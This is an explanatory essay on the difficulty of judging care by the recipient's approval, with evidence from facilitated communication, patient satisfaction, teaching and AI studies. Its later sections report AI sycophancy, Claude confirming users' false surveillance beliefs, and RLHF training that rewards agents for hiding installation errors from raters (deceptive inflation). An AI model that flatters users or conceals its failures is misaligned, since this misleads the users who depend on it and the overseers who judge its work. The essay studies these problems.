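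Staff at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, began using the method in 1991, and soon 25 people with autism were typing with help. Douglas Wheeler, John Jacobson and two colleagues set out to show sceptics that the typing was genuine, and published their results in 1993. SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts* reproduces their summary, and *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a post on a website critical of the method, gives a fuller account. The researchers chose the programme's 12 most competent typists, nine of whom were said to type full sentences regularly or hold long conversations. The nine facilitators believed firmly in the method and had a reputation for being especially committed to their clients.

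The facilitators told the clients that the study's main purpose was to show other people that facilitated communication was real. All 12 agreed to take part, through facilitated typing. Because nobody had yet established that the typed words were the clients' own, the researchers also obtained permission from parents, guardians or a committee. The study went on to find no evidence that the words were the clients' own.

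In the test, the typist looked at a picture of a familiar object and tried to name it, while a screen hid the picture from the facilitator. In some trials the facilitator saw no picture, and in others the typist had to type without physical help. In the rest, the facilitator saw a picture that was sometimes the same as the typist's and sometimes different. Staff who did not know the method judged the answers.

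In 180 trials, the researchers reported no clear case of a typist naming a picture that the facilitator had not also seen. When the two had different pictures, the only correct names typed were for the facilitator's, which shows that the facilitators had been choosing the words. Supporters of the method have objected that autistic people have trouble finding words, especially under pressure. That could explain silence or a wrong word, but not why a typist would name a picture that only the facilitator could see.

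The facilitators had no idea that they were shaping the messages, and the results devastated them. *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, by Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, reports that facilitators in general appear to be genuinely unaware of their part in the messages and are surprised when shown the evidence. In another 1993 experiment, by Eberlin and three colleagues, some facilitators reported new abilities in their clients during 20 hours of training, according to a summary also reproduced by SUNY Cortland. But when the researchers kept the same facilitators from seeing or hearing the questions, none of the 21 clients showed any unexpected ability to read, write or communicate.

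Mistakes about authorship did serious harm. The Oman Observer's *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026), first published in *The New York Times*, describes a 1992 case in which a 16-year-old autistic girl had apparently typed, with a facilitator, that her father and brother had sexually abused her. Lawyers in the case asked Howard Shane, a specialist in communication disorders, to test the method. He showed pictures to the girl and the facilitator separately, and every correct answer matched what the facilitator had seen. An accusation typed with this facilitator is therefore not evidence for or against abuse, and a girl who had been abused would have been no better able to report it this way.

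Later reviews reached the same conclusion as the early experiments. *Facilitated communication and authorship*, a systematic review from 2014, found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". In 2018 Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues searched for newer experiments on who writes the messages and found none (*Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*). They found three new studies that analysed messages from facilitated interviews without first checking who had written them. By then at least 19 professional and advocacy organisations had warned against the method.

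Newer methods avoid touch. In the Rapid Prompting Method, the helper holds up a letter board and the disabled person points to the letters. The Oman Observer's report describes a session in Texas in June 2026 with Soma Mukhopadhyay, who developed the method, and a 22-year-old autistic woman named Ally. Mukhopadhyay asked Ally to make up a story. Ally slowly spelled "Donna knows" and seemed to get stuck. Mukhopadhyay occasionally tapped her own thigh beneath the board or leaned towards a letter, and Ally eventually spelled "caring hurts". She added "She loves those who care for her", pointing quickly but distinctly, and her mother, aunt and grandmother smiled.

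Few responses would mean more to a carer. If the words are Ally's, her family has learned something important about how she experiences their care, but if they came from Mukhopadhyay's movements, the family has learned what Mukhopadhyay expected her to say. The smiles would be the same either way. Schlosser, Shane and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate, and Variants of These Methods*, looked for studies that could show who the author is and found none. Mukhopadhyay accepts that helpers can influence the spelling, but she and other practitioners refuse to take part in blinded tests, arguing that it is wrong to make severely disabled people prove themselves to sceptics.

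A better reason for caution about the sceptics' conclusion is that Mukhopadhyay's own son, Tito, learned with a letter board and went on to write and type by himself. At least one non-speaking person therefore had far more to say than others might have assumed, though Mukhopadhyay says that only about 15 of her thousands of students have gone on to write or type alone. Alexandra Woolgar, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, warns against underestimating people who do understand, as has happened to the patients with covert awareness. Jaswal Lab's *Video Abstract, Summary and FAQs* adds that tests like Wheeler's may not suit people with such an unusual developmental history, and reports a study that tracked spellers' eye movements instead. But eye movements alone do not show who chose the word, since the helper may have prompted them. Woolgar is taking a more useful approach by running her own blinded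 tests, along with a study of electrical activity in the brain that requires no spelling.

In general, a response counts as feedback only if the carer did not write it. Suppose a facilitator believes that her client likes his new home. She will type that he likes it even if he hates it, so the message is no evidence of what he thinks. Worse, she will take it as confirmation and grow more confident, although the message only repeats her own opinion.

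Few carers supply the whole of a dependent's response, but many supply part of it when they interpret it. A mother decides that a cry means hunger, and a nurse with twelve other patients may see a grimace as mild. One can test how much of a response belongs to the dependent by asking whether it would have been different if the dependent's condition had changed and the carer's beliefs had not. Sesha's gaze passes this test well, because it went to the leaf while Peggy was thinking about exercises. Bodien and colleagues' scans also pass well, because automated procedures analysed the brain activity and the staff who examined patients at the bedside did not know the scan results. The facilitators' sincerity shows that carers cannot apply the test by examining their own consciences. Somebody else has to keep them from knowing what response to expect.

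### Judging on another's behalf

In 2013, Tronto accepted that third parties could assess care. In *The Deeply Political Act of Caring*, an excerpt from her short 2015 book, Tronto (2016) observes that a baby or a patient in a coma may not say thank you, but that care is still not complete until the need is met. Finding out whether it has been met means "looking again at the situation". This is fairly easy when the need is the same for every patient, as with unbroken skin.

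Care is much harder to judge when its quality depends on what this particular person would have wanted. When patients cannot decide about their treatment, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, most often a close relative. The surrogate passes on any wishes the patient has expressed or, if there are none, uses the patient's values to work out what they would choose. To test how well surrogates do this, researchers have described imaginary illnesses to patients who can still speak, asked which treatments they would want, and asked their surrogates to predict the answers. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 such studies and found that surrogates were right 68% of the time.

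Most of these questions are about accepting or refusing a treatment, so random guessing would be right about half the time. Surrogates were no more accurate when patients had chosen them or had discussed their wishes with them beforehand. Even a careful surrogate can be wrong. A daughter may know her father well and still not know what he would think about a ventilator, because he has never seriously thought about it. But a surrogate who is wrong about one choice in three is a weak substitute for the patient's own answer, and in real cases the patient cannot point out the mistakes.

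Expert judges bring a different difficulty, which a study of AI systems shows clearly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had four AI models write a total of 360 answers to invented messages from people with mental health problems. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales together and discussing practice cases. They then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the risk of harm.

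The three psychiatrists agreed very little. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. Anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and the pooled figure was 0.269, so nearly three-quarters of the variation came from the raters and measurement error. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the pooled figure to 0.525, which counts only as fair.

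Agreement was worst on "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer set out the limits of what an AI can do. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure of agreement, was −0.203 for this factor, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague had given a 4. Interviews showed why they disagreed. The strict rater gave a high mark only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient rater was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested seeing a professional.

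Three raters are too few to show how psychiatrists in general would divide. Some of the low figures also reflect how little the scores varied, since a rater who gives almost every answer a 2 can show little agreement with anyone about which answers are better. But the disagreement seemed to come from different, reasonable priorities rather than carelessness. One psychiatrist asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, another whether it would lead the person to seek help, and the third whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. They disagreed more about answers on suicide, where a mistake could be fatal, than about answers on attention deficit disorder, though the difference was a modest 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

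A developer who averaged the 4 and the 2 would get a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right. One who hired only the lenient rater would conclude that the models set boundaries fairly well, while one who hired only the strict rater would conclude that they nearly always failed. Developers face the same choice of standard when they use AI systems as substitute judges or consult panels of people from the communities concerned. Wheeler and his colleagues could settle their question because they knew which picture was on the card, but these users were invented, so nobody could follow them for a year to see which psychiatrist had been right.

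A proxy judge may also have something to gain from the verdict. The philosopher Uma Narayan pointed out in 1995 that the British justified their rule of India to the public at home as care that would make Indians Christian, civilised and generally better off, not as a way of exploiting other people's goods, property and labour. Tronto retells this in her 2013 book as a warning against assuming that whatever people call care is good. The recognition claim answers the colonial case well, because on that view Indians who did not recognise British rule as care did not receive any. That protection is weaker once third parties may judge, since the British public could, in a sense, assess the care but was also profiting from it.

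Indians could say what they thought of British rule, and treating them as children who could not judge it was part of the abuse. In *The Relationship of Care and Power*, Jesenková (2025) draws on Tronto to explain how this happens in care more widely. Powerful people define the needs of others, which helps them keep their power, and carers who believe they know best treat adults as infants. Her remedy is responsiveness, which means attending to the other person's position as that person expresses it, instead of imagining oneself in their place. Her argument is a good reason to appoint a proxy only for questions the dependent cannot answer, and to let somebody other than the carer decide which questions those are. Responsiveness helps less with a patient in a coma, who expresses nothing to attend to.

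### No one of the carer's own ability

A therapist can tell Peggy which exercises Sesha needs, and a second nurse can reassess a patient's pain if the first score looks too low. They make mistakes, disagree with one another and sometimes have interests of their own, but they are as capable as the carer, so they can follow what she is doing and say why they think it is wrong. People served by a superhuman AI system would have no person as capable as the system to consult, like Hinton's five-year-old with no other adults to ask.

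People who could not judge a system's care would still have some checks on it. They could complain of pain or fear, although the system might reduce complaints by soothing them in ways that did them no good, as an overdose of sedative does. They could also run blinded tests wherever they knew the right answer in advance. Wheeler's test needed no more skill than the facilitators had, and a child could have checked whether the typed word matched the picture on the card. Such tests would have limited use, though, because people would turn to the system mostly for answers they did not already have.

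The second opinion is the hardest thing to replace. Parents who doubt a doctor's plan for their baby can take the baby to another doctor, who understands both what the baby needs and what the first doctor is proposing. People who doubted a superhuman system's plan would understand a good deal about their own needs but perhaps very little about the plan. They could ask another AI system of similar ability to assess it, but they would be no better qualified to judge that system's work than the first one's.

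## People who misjudge the help they received

Most adults can say what they thought of a doctor, a lecture or a computer program, so nobody has to infer their opinion from facial expressions or brain scans. Health plans, universities and AI developers collect many of these opinions, partly because they are cheap to collect. Researchers test how informative the opinions are by comparing them with a separate measure of the benefit, such as a medical record, an exam or a log of working time.

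### Patients

Chang and colleagues (2006), in *Patients' global ratings of their health care*, studied 236 people aged 65 or over in two American managed-care plans whose health was at risk of declining. After 13 months of care, the patients rated it on a standard questionnaire. The researchers compared the ratings with what the doctors had done. They assessed this from medical records and some interviews, using 207 quality measures for 22 conditions, including pneumonia, heart disease, malnutrition and urinary incontinence.

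In a study of 236 patients that the research organisation RAND helped lead, patients rated their care 9 out of 10 on average but had received the recommended care only 55% of the time (RAND, 2006). The two figures are not directly comparable, because a patient who gives a 9 isn't claiming to have had 90% of the recommended care. More importantly, patients who had received more of the recommended care did not give significantly higher ratings, while those whose doctors communicated better did. A study of this size could miss a weak link between recommended care and ratings, especially if most of the ratings are close to the top of the scale, but a health plan would still have learned very little from these ratings about which of its patients were treated best.

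The patients were probably right about the communication, which is part of good care and which they could observe themselves. They were much less likely to notice an omission. If a doctor never orders a test that is recommended in the guidelines, the appointment still seems complete to a patient who has never heard of the test.

People who know the alternatives do seem to judge better. *Comparison of Perceived and Technical Healthcare Quality in Primary Health Facilities* compared the opinions of clients and staff at clinics in Ghana with measures of technical quality. The staff's opinions had a correlation of 0.46 with technical quality, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For clients, the correlation was −0.10, so they tended to rate the technically better clinics very slightly worse. The staff may have flattered their own clinics, but they still had a much better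 idea of which clinics were good.

*Patient-reported experience and quality of care for people with schizophrenia* compared patients' answers with an audit of the British health service trusts that treated them. Patients' ratings of their own mental health outcome had a correlation of 0.33 with the audited quality of care, while their satisfaction had a correlation of 0.21, which was not statistically significant. The difference is small and may be chance, but it makes sense that patients can report how they are doing more reliably than they can grade the service. Satisfaction was associated with one item in the audit, care planning, which patients may be able to see for themselves. The quality of drug treatment was significantly associated with patients' ratings of their outcome but not with their satisfaction.

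Following recommendations matters mainly because it should keep people alive and well, so researchers have also compared patients' satisfaction ratings with their later health and survival. In *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012), Fenton, Jerant and colleagues used a national survey of 51,946 American adults, each of whom took part for two years. In the first year, participants reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and they also rated their care overall. The researchers had death records for 36,428 of these people, covering an average of 3.9 years, during which 1,396 died.

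The most satisfied quarter of patients had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter, after Fenton and colleagues adjusted for age, income, insurance, illness, earlier use of health care and several other differences. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 5% to 53%. The most satisfied patients also had 12% higher odds of a hospital stay in the second year and spent 9% more on prescription drugs.

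Fenton and colleagues suggest that unnecessary treatment may explain part of this. Patients often ask for tests and drugs that will do them little or no good, doctors often agree, and the patients are more satisfied as a result. Every extra procedure carries some risk. A patient whose back pain would have cleared up anyway may credit a needless scan for the recovery.

The most satisfied patients reported better health than the others, which is evidence against the explanation that sick people rely on their doctors more, like them more, and die sooner for reasons unrelated to their care. When the researchers excluded people who rated their health as poor and had three or more chronic diseases, the most satisfied patients' extra risk of death rose from 26% to 44%.

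Three of the same researchers later studied the question with more data in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019). The study covered 92,952 adults, of whom 907 died during the two-year survey. When the researchers adjusted only for age, sex, income and other social differences, satisfaction had no significant link with death. When they also adjusted for how healthy people said they were, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying than the least satisfied. This link appeared only in women.

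A result that depends on adjusting for self-reported health may have nothing to do with bad medicine. Suppose that some people are cheerful about everything, including their doctors and their own health. A cheerful woman who calls her health "good" will then be sicker, on average, than a gloomy woman who says the same. Among women who report equal health, the more satisfied would therefore die sooner, even if their doctors had treated them all alike. Jerant and colleagues also adjusted for smoking, chronic conditions, prescriptions and hospital stays, and the link stayed as strong. That counts against this explanation, but these measure illness only roughly. The two studies don't show that satisfying patients kills them, but they also didn't find that the most satisfied patients lived longer.

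### Students

In a classroom, researchers can avoid most of these doubts by randomly assigning people to different kinds of help. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) did this in large introductory physics courses at Harvard, in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*. Some students had active classes that required them to take part, while others listened to lectures from experienced, highly rated teachers. Both groups had the same content and handouts, and the instructors did not try to persuade anyone that either method was better. The students in the active classes learned more than those in the lectures but felt they had learned less.

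The Hechinger Report lists some of the statements that students rated. The lecture students agreed more strongly that they had enjoyed the class and learned a great deal, that the instructor was effective, and that they wished all their physics courses were taught this way. The researchers repeated the experiment the following semester and got the same result.

Deslauriers and colleagues think the students correctly noticed that active classes were harder work, but mistook the effort for a sign that they were learning badly. People cannot observe their own learning directly, so they have to infer it from something else. A clear lecture makes it easy for listeners to feel that they have understood, and they may not find out otherwise until they try a problem alone. In TheScienceBreaker, Deslauriers and Logan McCarty compare the lecture to a medical treatment that "just makes us feel like we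 are being cured". This resembles the case in which bad care looks more attractive than good care, so approval is slight evidence that the care is bad.

Students in ordinary courses seem to have a similar preference. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 77% of students in lecture-based classes felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of group activity. This difference is consistent with what the Harvard experiment would lead us to expect, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone was mistaken, because the students were in different classes.

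Medical students in Texas judged the two methods correctly. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) taught 146 second-year students about high blood pressure one day and about reading electrocardiograms the next. Each student had a lecture on one day and an interactive session on the other, in random order. In the interactive sessions, teams of four to six students discussed questions about clinical cases before the instructor explained the answers. In the lectures, the instructor talked through the same cases and questions. Afterwards the students rated their learning and took a 12-question test, which other faculty members had written without seeing the lesson materials.

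The interactive session raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. It raised students' ratings of how much they felt they had learned by 0.56 standard deviations. If the medical school had chosen its teaching method by these ratings, it would have chosen the better one.

Their ratings were a poorer guide to who had benefited. Boedeker and colleagues divided the students by their grades from the previous year. In the lower half, the interactive session raised test scores by about 0.48 standard deviations. In the upper half, it raised them by only 0.05, which could easily be chance, yet those students' ratings of how much they had learned rose by 0.48 standard deviations. The test may have been too short to detect what the stronger students gained, or they may have liked the session and taken this as a sign of learning, much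 as the Harvard students had done with their lectures.

The medical students may have preferred the better method because it was familiar. They had already had a year of team-based learning, so they were used to the effort of working in groups. Deslauriers and colleagues note that students can discover the value of active classes for themselves over a semester. People may therefore learn to judge a kind of help by using it repeatedly, as long as they sometimes find out how well it worked. Students find out from exams, but many people who receive help never get a comparable measure.

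### Software developers

Professional programmers ought to be good judges of a programming tool, and in early 2025 many were already using AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how much it helped 16 of them. These developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects, had worked on those projects for five years on average, and were paid $150 an hour to take part.

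Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with the AI models Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each on average, and recorded their times.

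Before the study, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%. The confidence interval for the slowdown was wide, from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they estimated. Outside experts in economics and machine learning also wrongly predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

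The slowdown result is now dated, since it came from early-2025 tools and people working on code they knew extremely well. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that later systems might speed up the same developers. The misperception is more interesting, because the developers themselves recorded the evidence against their belief. If that belief had affected their records, it should have made the AI tasks look faster. The researchers also had many hours of screen recordings. After examining 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, they could not rule out some influence from the experiment's design but thought it unlikely to be the main cause.

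The developers probably struggled to judge AI's effect mainly because they never did the same task twice. A developer who finished a task with AI in two hours could only guess how long it would have taken without it. Each developer did about 15 tasks on average, roughly half of them with AI, and the tasks ranged from minutes to hours of work. A 19% difference is nearly impossible to notice across so few and such varied tasks. The researchers found it by combining all the developers' tasks and using the developers' own predictions to adjust for how hard each task was.

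That explains why the developers didn't notice the slowdown, but not why they were confident of a speedup. They may have kept their original expectation, since 20% is close to 24%. Work may also have felt faster when it took less effort. If so, they made the Harvard students' mistake in reverse, by taking ease as a sign of progress.

METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, on more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include no effect.

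METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than these figures, because the developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join the study. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. One completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. The lower pay, now $50 an hour, probably also made people more selective.

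Withholding even a few tasks can distort the result substantially. Suppose developers withhold one task in five, and all the tasks would take equally long without AI. If AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks they submit and would save 50% on the ones they withhold, the saving across all the tasks would be about 13%, more than three times the 4% the study would measure.

The developers may well have been right about the tasks they withheld. But the developers in the first study were confident too, and METR could show that they were wrong only because they agreed to do half of their tasks without AI. This method cannot measure the effect of a kind of help once people are unwilling to do without it. METR is considering higher pay, shorter and more intensive experiments, and fixed tasks that the developers do not choose. It could also have each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely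 without it, but the keenest users would then be even less likely to sign up.

### People who ask AI for advice

Researchers can time a programmer's task and compare the result with the programmer's opinion of the help. Advice about a marriage or a quarrel with a neighbour has no clear end point to time, so a second measurement is much harder to find. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in the conversations themselves. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, and did not read the users' messages themselves.

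They looked for three ways a conversation might disempower the user. It could lead the user to false beliefs about reality, the user could hand over moral judgements to the AI, or the user could hand over decisions and actions that ought to reflect personal values. In some severe cases, Claude told users in capital letters that their suspicions of surveillance were "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

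Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, conversations with severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, occurred about once in every 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of potential harm, moderate and severe cases had a higher share of thumbs up than the overall baseline. The pattern was similar across subject areas, so people rating personal advice more generously than code does not fully explain it.

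These ratings are for conversations that were risky but not necessarily bad. Someone can ask an AI to write a difficult message, send it unchanged and be glad they did. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened. When users had apparently come to believe something false, their ratings were still above the baseline. Most of these users kept believing it, and some acted on it by ending relationships or confronting the people they suspected. When users had acted against their own values, their ratings were well below the baseline. Some had sent messages the AI had drafted and regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

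This contrast is partly a result of the method, because the researchers identified many of the second group by their regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to press thumbs up. The first group is better evidence that people can approve of conversations that harmed them. Someone who now believes that his colleagues are conspiring against him will probably be grateful to the system that confirmed this belief, because the conversation has changed the standard he uses to judge it.

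There are other reasons for caution. Claude models classified the conversations, and more than 95% of their labels were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. Users choose which conversations to rate, and those who ask an AI for instructions across a hundred messages presumably already like it. Sharma and colleagues also could not know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

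Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, could make that comparison because they controlled how the AI answered. They studied sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. In the longest of their five studies, they randomly divided 1,364 American adults into four groups. One group talked to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. A second talked to a neutral version that offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a third talked to a version that challenged their views. The fourth had no AI conversations.

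The AI groups had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where the user might be doing something unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help somebody or neglecting sleep, because easy agreement could do damage there. In ratings after each conversation, participants with the sycophantic version felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to follow the advice. Their feeling of being understood also grew over the three weeks, although the system had no memory of earlier conversations.

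Feeling understood by another person usually brings other benefits, such as closer relationships and more willingness to admit that one may be wrong. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic group did not feel significantly more understood by other people than the neutral group did, and was no more intellectually humble. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent about as much time with others.

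Participants in the neutral group felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and further analysis suggested that this narrower gap accounted for part of the fall in satisfaction. If so, the AI had raised the standard by which participants judged their friends, even though the friends hadn't become any worse. A participant who rated each conversation as it ended could not have known this, because the effect was on other relationships and appeared over weeks.

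The fall was only 0.19 points, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. It was also self-reported, so the study compares how people felt about the AI with how they felt about the rest of their lives. The researchers didn't check whether people who followed the advice were better off, but they did analyse its content and found that the sycophantic version's advice was more self-centred and less considerate of others. In another study in the paper, 391 people rated the sycophantic version significantly higher than the neutral one for emotional support, but not for practical information.

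### A wish to defer

The high ratings for AI advice may not be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues suggest they could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Deferring is often sensible, as when children follow their parents' guidance, and some adults willingly enter relationships in which they give up authority. A user who wants to stop worrying about a message to his landlord gets what he wanted when the AI writes it, so his thumbs up is accurate.

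Ibrahim and colleagues' last study gives this reply some support. They had 500 people talk briefly to all three versions of the AI, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%. The people who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They seem to have known fairly well what they were choosing, so it is hard to call their choice a misjudgement.

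But people who defer usually want to defer to somebody who knows better. A patient may be relieved to leave a decision to his surgeon, but his relief doesn't show that the surgeon chose well. The reply also fits the surveillance conversations badly, because a user who asks whether his neighbours are spying on him presumably wants the truth. If the AI wrongly says yes, he hasn't got what he wanted, even if he is pleased with the answer.

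The same goes for the developers in METR's first study. They might reasonably have accepted a 19% longer working day in exchange for easier work, but they could not have made that choice because they thought AI was saving them time. One way to separate such mistakes from real preferences would be to tell people about the help's downsides and see whether they still want it. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly propose testing whether warnings about the later effects of sycophantic AI would change which version people choose.

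## What training on approval does to an AI system

When someone prefers a flattering answer, the choice mostly affects that person. If a developer trains an AI system on that choice, other people get more flattering answers too. How much more flattering depends on what people respond to when they choose, and the mathematics of RLHF describes this relationship fairly precisely.

### From choices to scores

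*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to complicated tasks in simulated robotics and Atari games. A contractor watched two clips of a robot's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marked the better one. The reward model learned from these choices while the robot was still training, so people kept judging new behaviour as the robot improved. With a language model, people compare two answers to the same request instead of two clips.

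A formula called the Bradley-Terry model connects the reward model's scores to people's choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, by two points 88%, and by five points more than 99%. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. If 73 out of 100 people choose one answer over another, the best-fitting scores put it about one point ahead. Chess ratings work in much the same way.

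This works well when people can see what matters. Most people can recognise a good backflip, for example, though few could define one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which a person made in less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring rule by hand, but the robot trained on that rule did a much less elegant flip.

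Suppose raters respond to an answer's quality plus its surface appeal, such as a confident tone or agreement with the user. Answer A has quality 5 and appeal 1, for a total of 6. Answer B has quality 3 and appeal 4, for a total of 7. By the formula, raters prefer B 73% of the time, and the reward model learns to score B one point higher. If raters responded to quality alone, they would prefer A 88% of the time.

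Collecting more choices would only make the 73% figure more precise. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. If raters judged by quality but answered at random that often, they would still prefer A 84% of the time, and the reward model would still rank A first. Unlike random mistakes, which only weaken the correct ranking, a shared taste for appeal can reverse it.

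In the last step, the developer trains the system towards higher scores while limiting how far it moves from its starting behaviour. In the standard idealised version, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(β × score), where β is the strength of the training. The table shows what happens if the system initially gives A and B equally often.

| Strength of training (β) | Share of answers that are B | Average score | Average quality |
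|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 50% | 6.50 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 6.73 | 3.54 |
| 2 | 88% | 6.88 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 99% | 6.99 | 3.01 |

The average score rises with every step while the average quality falls, so a developer who saw only the scores would conclude that training was going well.

### Selection without intent

An ordinary carer who misreads her patients still has her own reasons for what she does. She knows how wounds heal, wants her patient's wound to heal, and will probably worry if it starts to smell, even if the patient thanks her warmly. Nothing in the example above gives the system comparable reasons. It may contain the knowledge needed to recognize that B is worse, but training strengthens whatever scored well, and responses that used that knowledge scored badly.

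Training also tries far more behaviors than a person could. A nurse might try a few ways of talking to patients in a year and drop the ones the patients dislike. Training generates huge numbers of answers and makes the higher-scoring ones a little more likely each time. If any habit wins approval without improving the work, training has a good chance of finding it, even if nobody has thought of it before.

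OpenAI's 2017 post describes an early case in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, with people judging its attempts through a camera. The hand began stopping in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle although the hand was not holding anything. There is no reason to suppose that the program had any notion of a camera, a viewer or a trick. People approved of movements that happened to look like grasping, and training made those movements more common. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth.

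DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, a post on the same research, described people's ability to spot and correct undesired behaviour as a crucial part of any safety system. The robot hand is an example of this, but only because somebody other than the people who had approved of the clips noticed what it was doing.

This does not mean that training on approval usually makes systems worse. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its quality and its appeal, and the two vary independently. Selecting for high scores then improves both, in proportion to their variances. When they vary equally, half of the gain in score comes from quality. When the standard deviation of appeal is three times that of quality, only a tenth does. Quality falls only when better answers tend to be so much less appealing that they score lower overall, as may happen when the truth is unwelcome. This would explain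 how RLHF can produce useful assistants and still encourage particular bad habits.

### Raters who see only part of the work

The white lines fixed only one camera's view, but AI agents now do much of their work in files and on websites that the user never opens. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF would do if raters saw only part of what happened. In their model, raters form a belief about the rest and choose based on it. Ordinary RLHF then trains the system to maximise how good its work looks to the rater, given that belief.

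In one example, an agent installs software and the rater reads only a log. The agent can skip a package, try to install it normally so that any error appears in the log, or try to install it with an added instruction that discards error messages. An empty log might therefore mean that the agent never tried, or that it tried, failed and hid the failure.

Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that skipping the installation is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. If the rater thinks there is a chance p that an empty log conceals a failure, the log looks worth −6p, which is better than an honest error message unless p is above 83%. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent hides errors, so only a very suspicious rater would avoid rewarding the agent for hiding them.

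Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation because the agent scores better by increasing how much the rater overestimates its work. They also describe an opposite fault, overjustification, in which the agent gives up real performance to avoid being underestimated. In their second example, a successful installation leaves no trace, so a sceptical rater may assume that the agent did nothing. The agent then learns to print long logs that the rater would rather not read. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting with an advisor reviewing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Many nurses have a similar problem with paperwork.

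They proved that if the behaviour that scores best is not also the best behaviour, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. It also assumes that raters are more consistent than real people, which probably makes the result optimistic.

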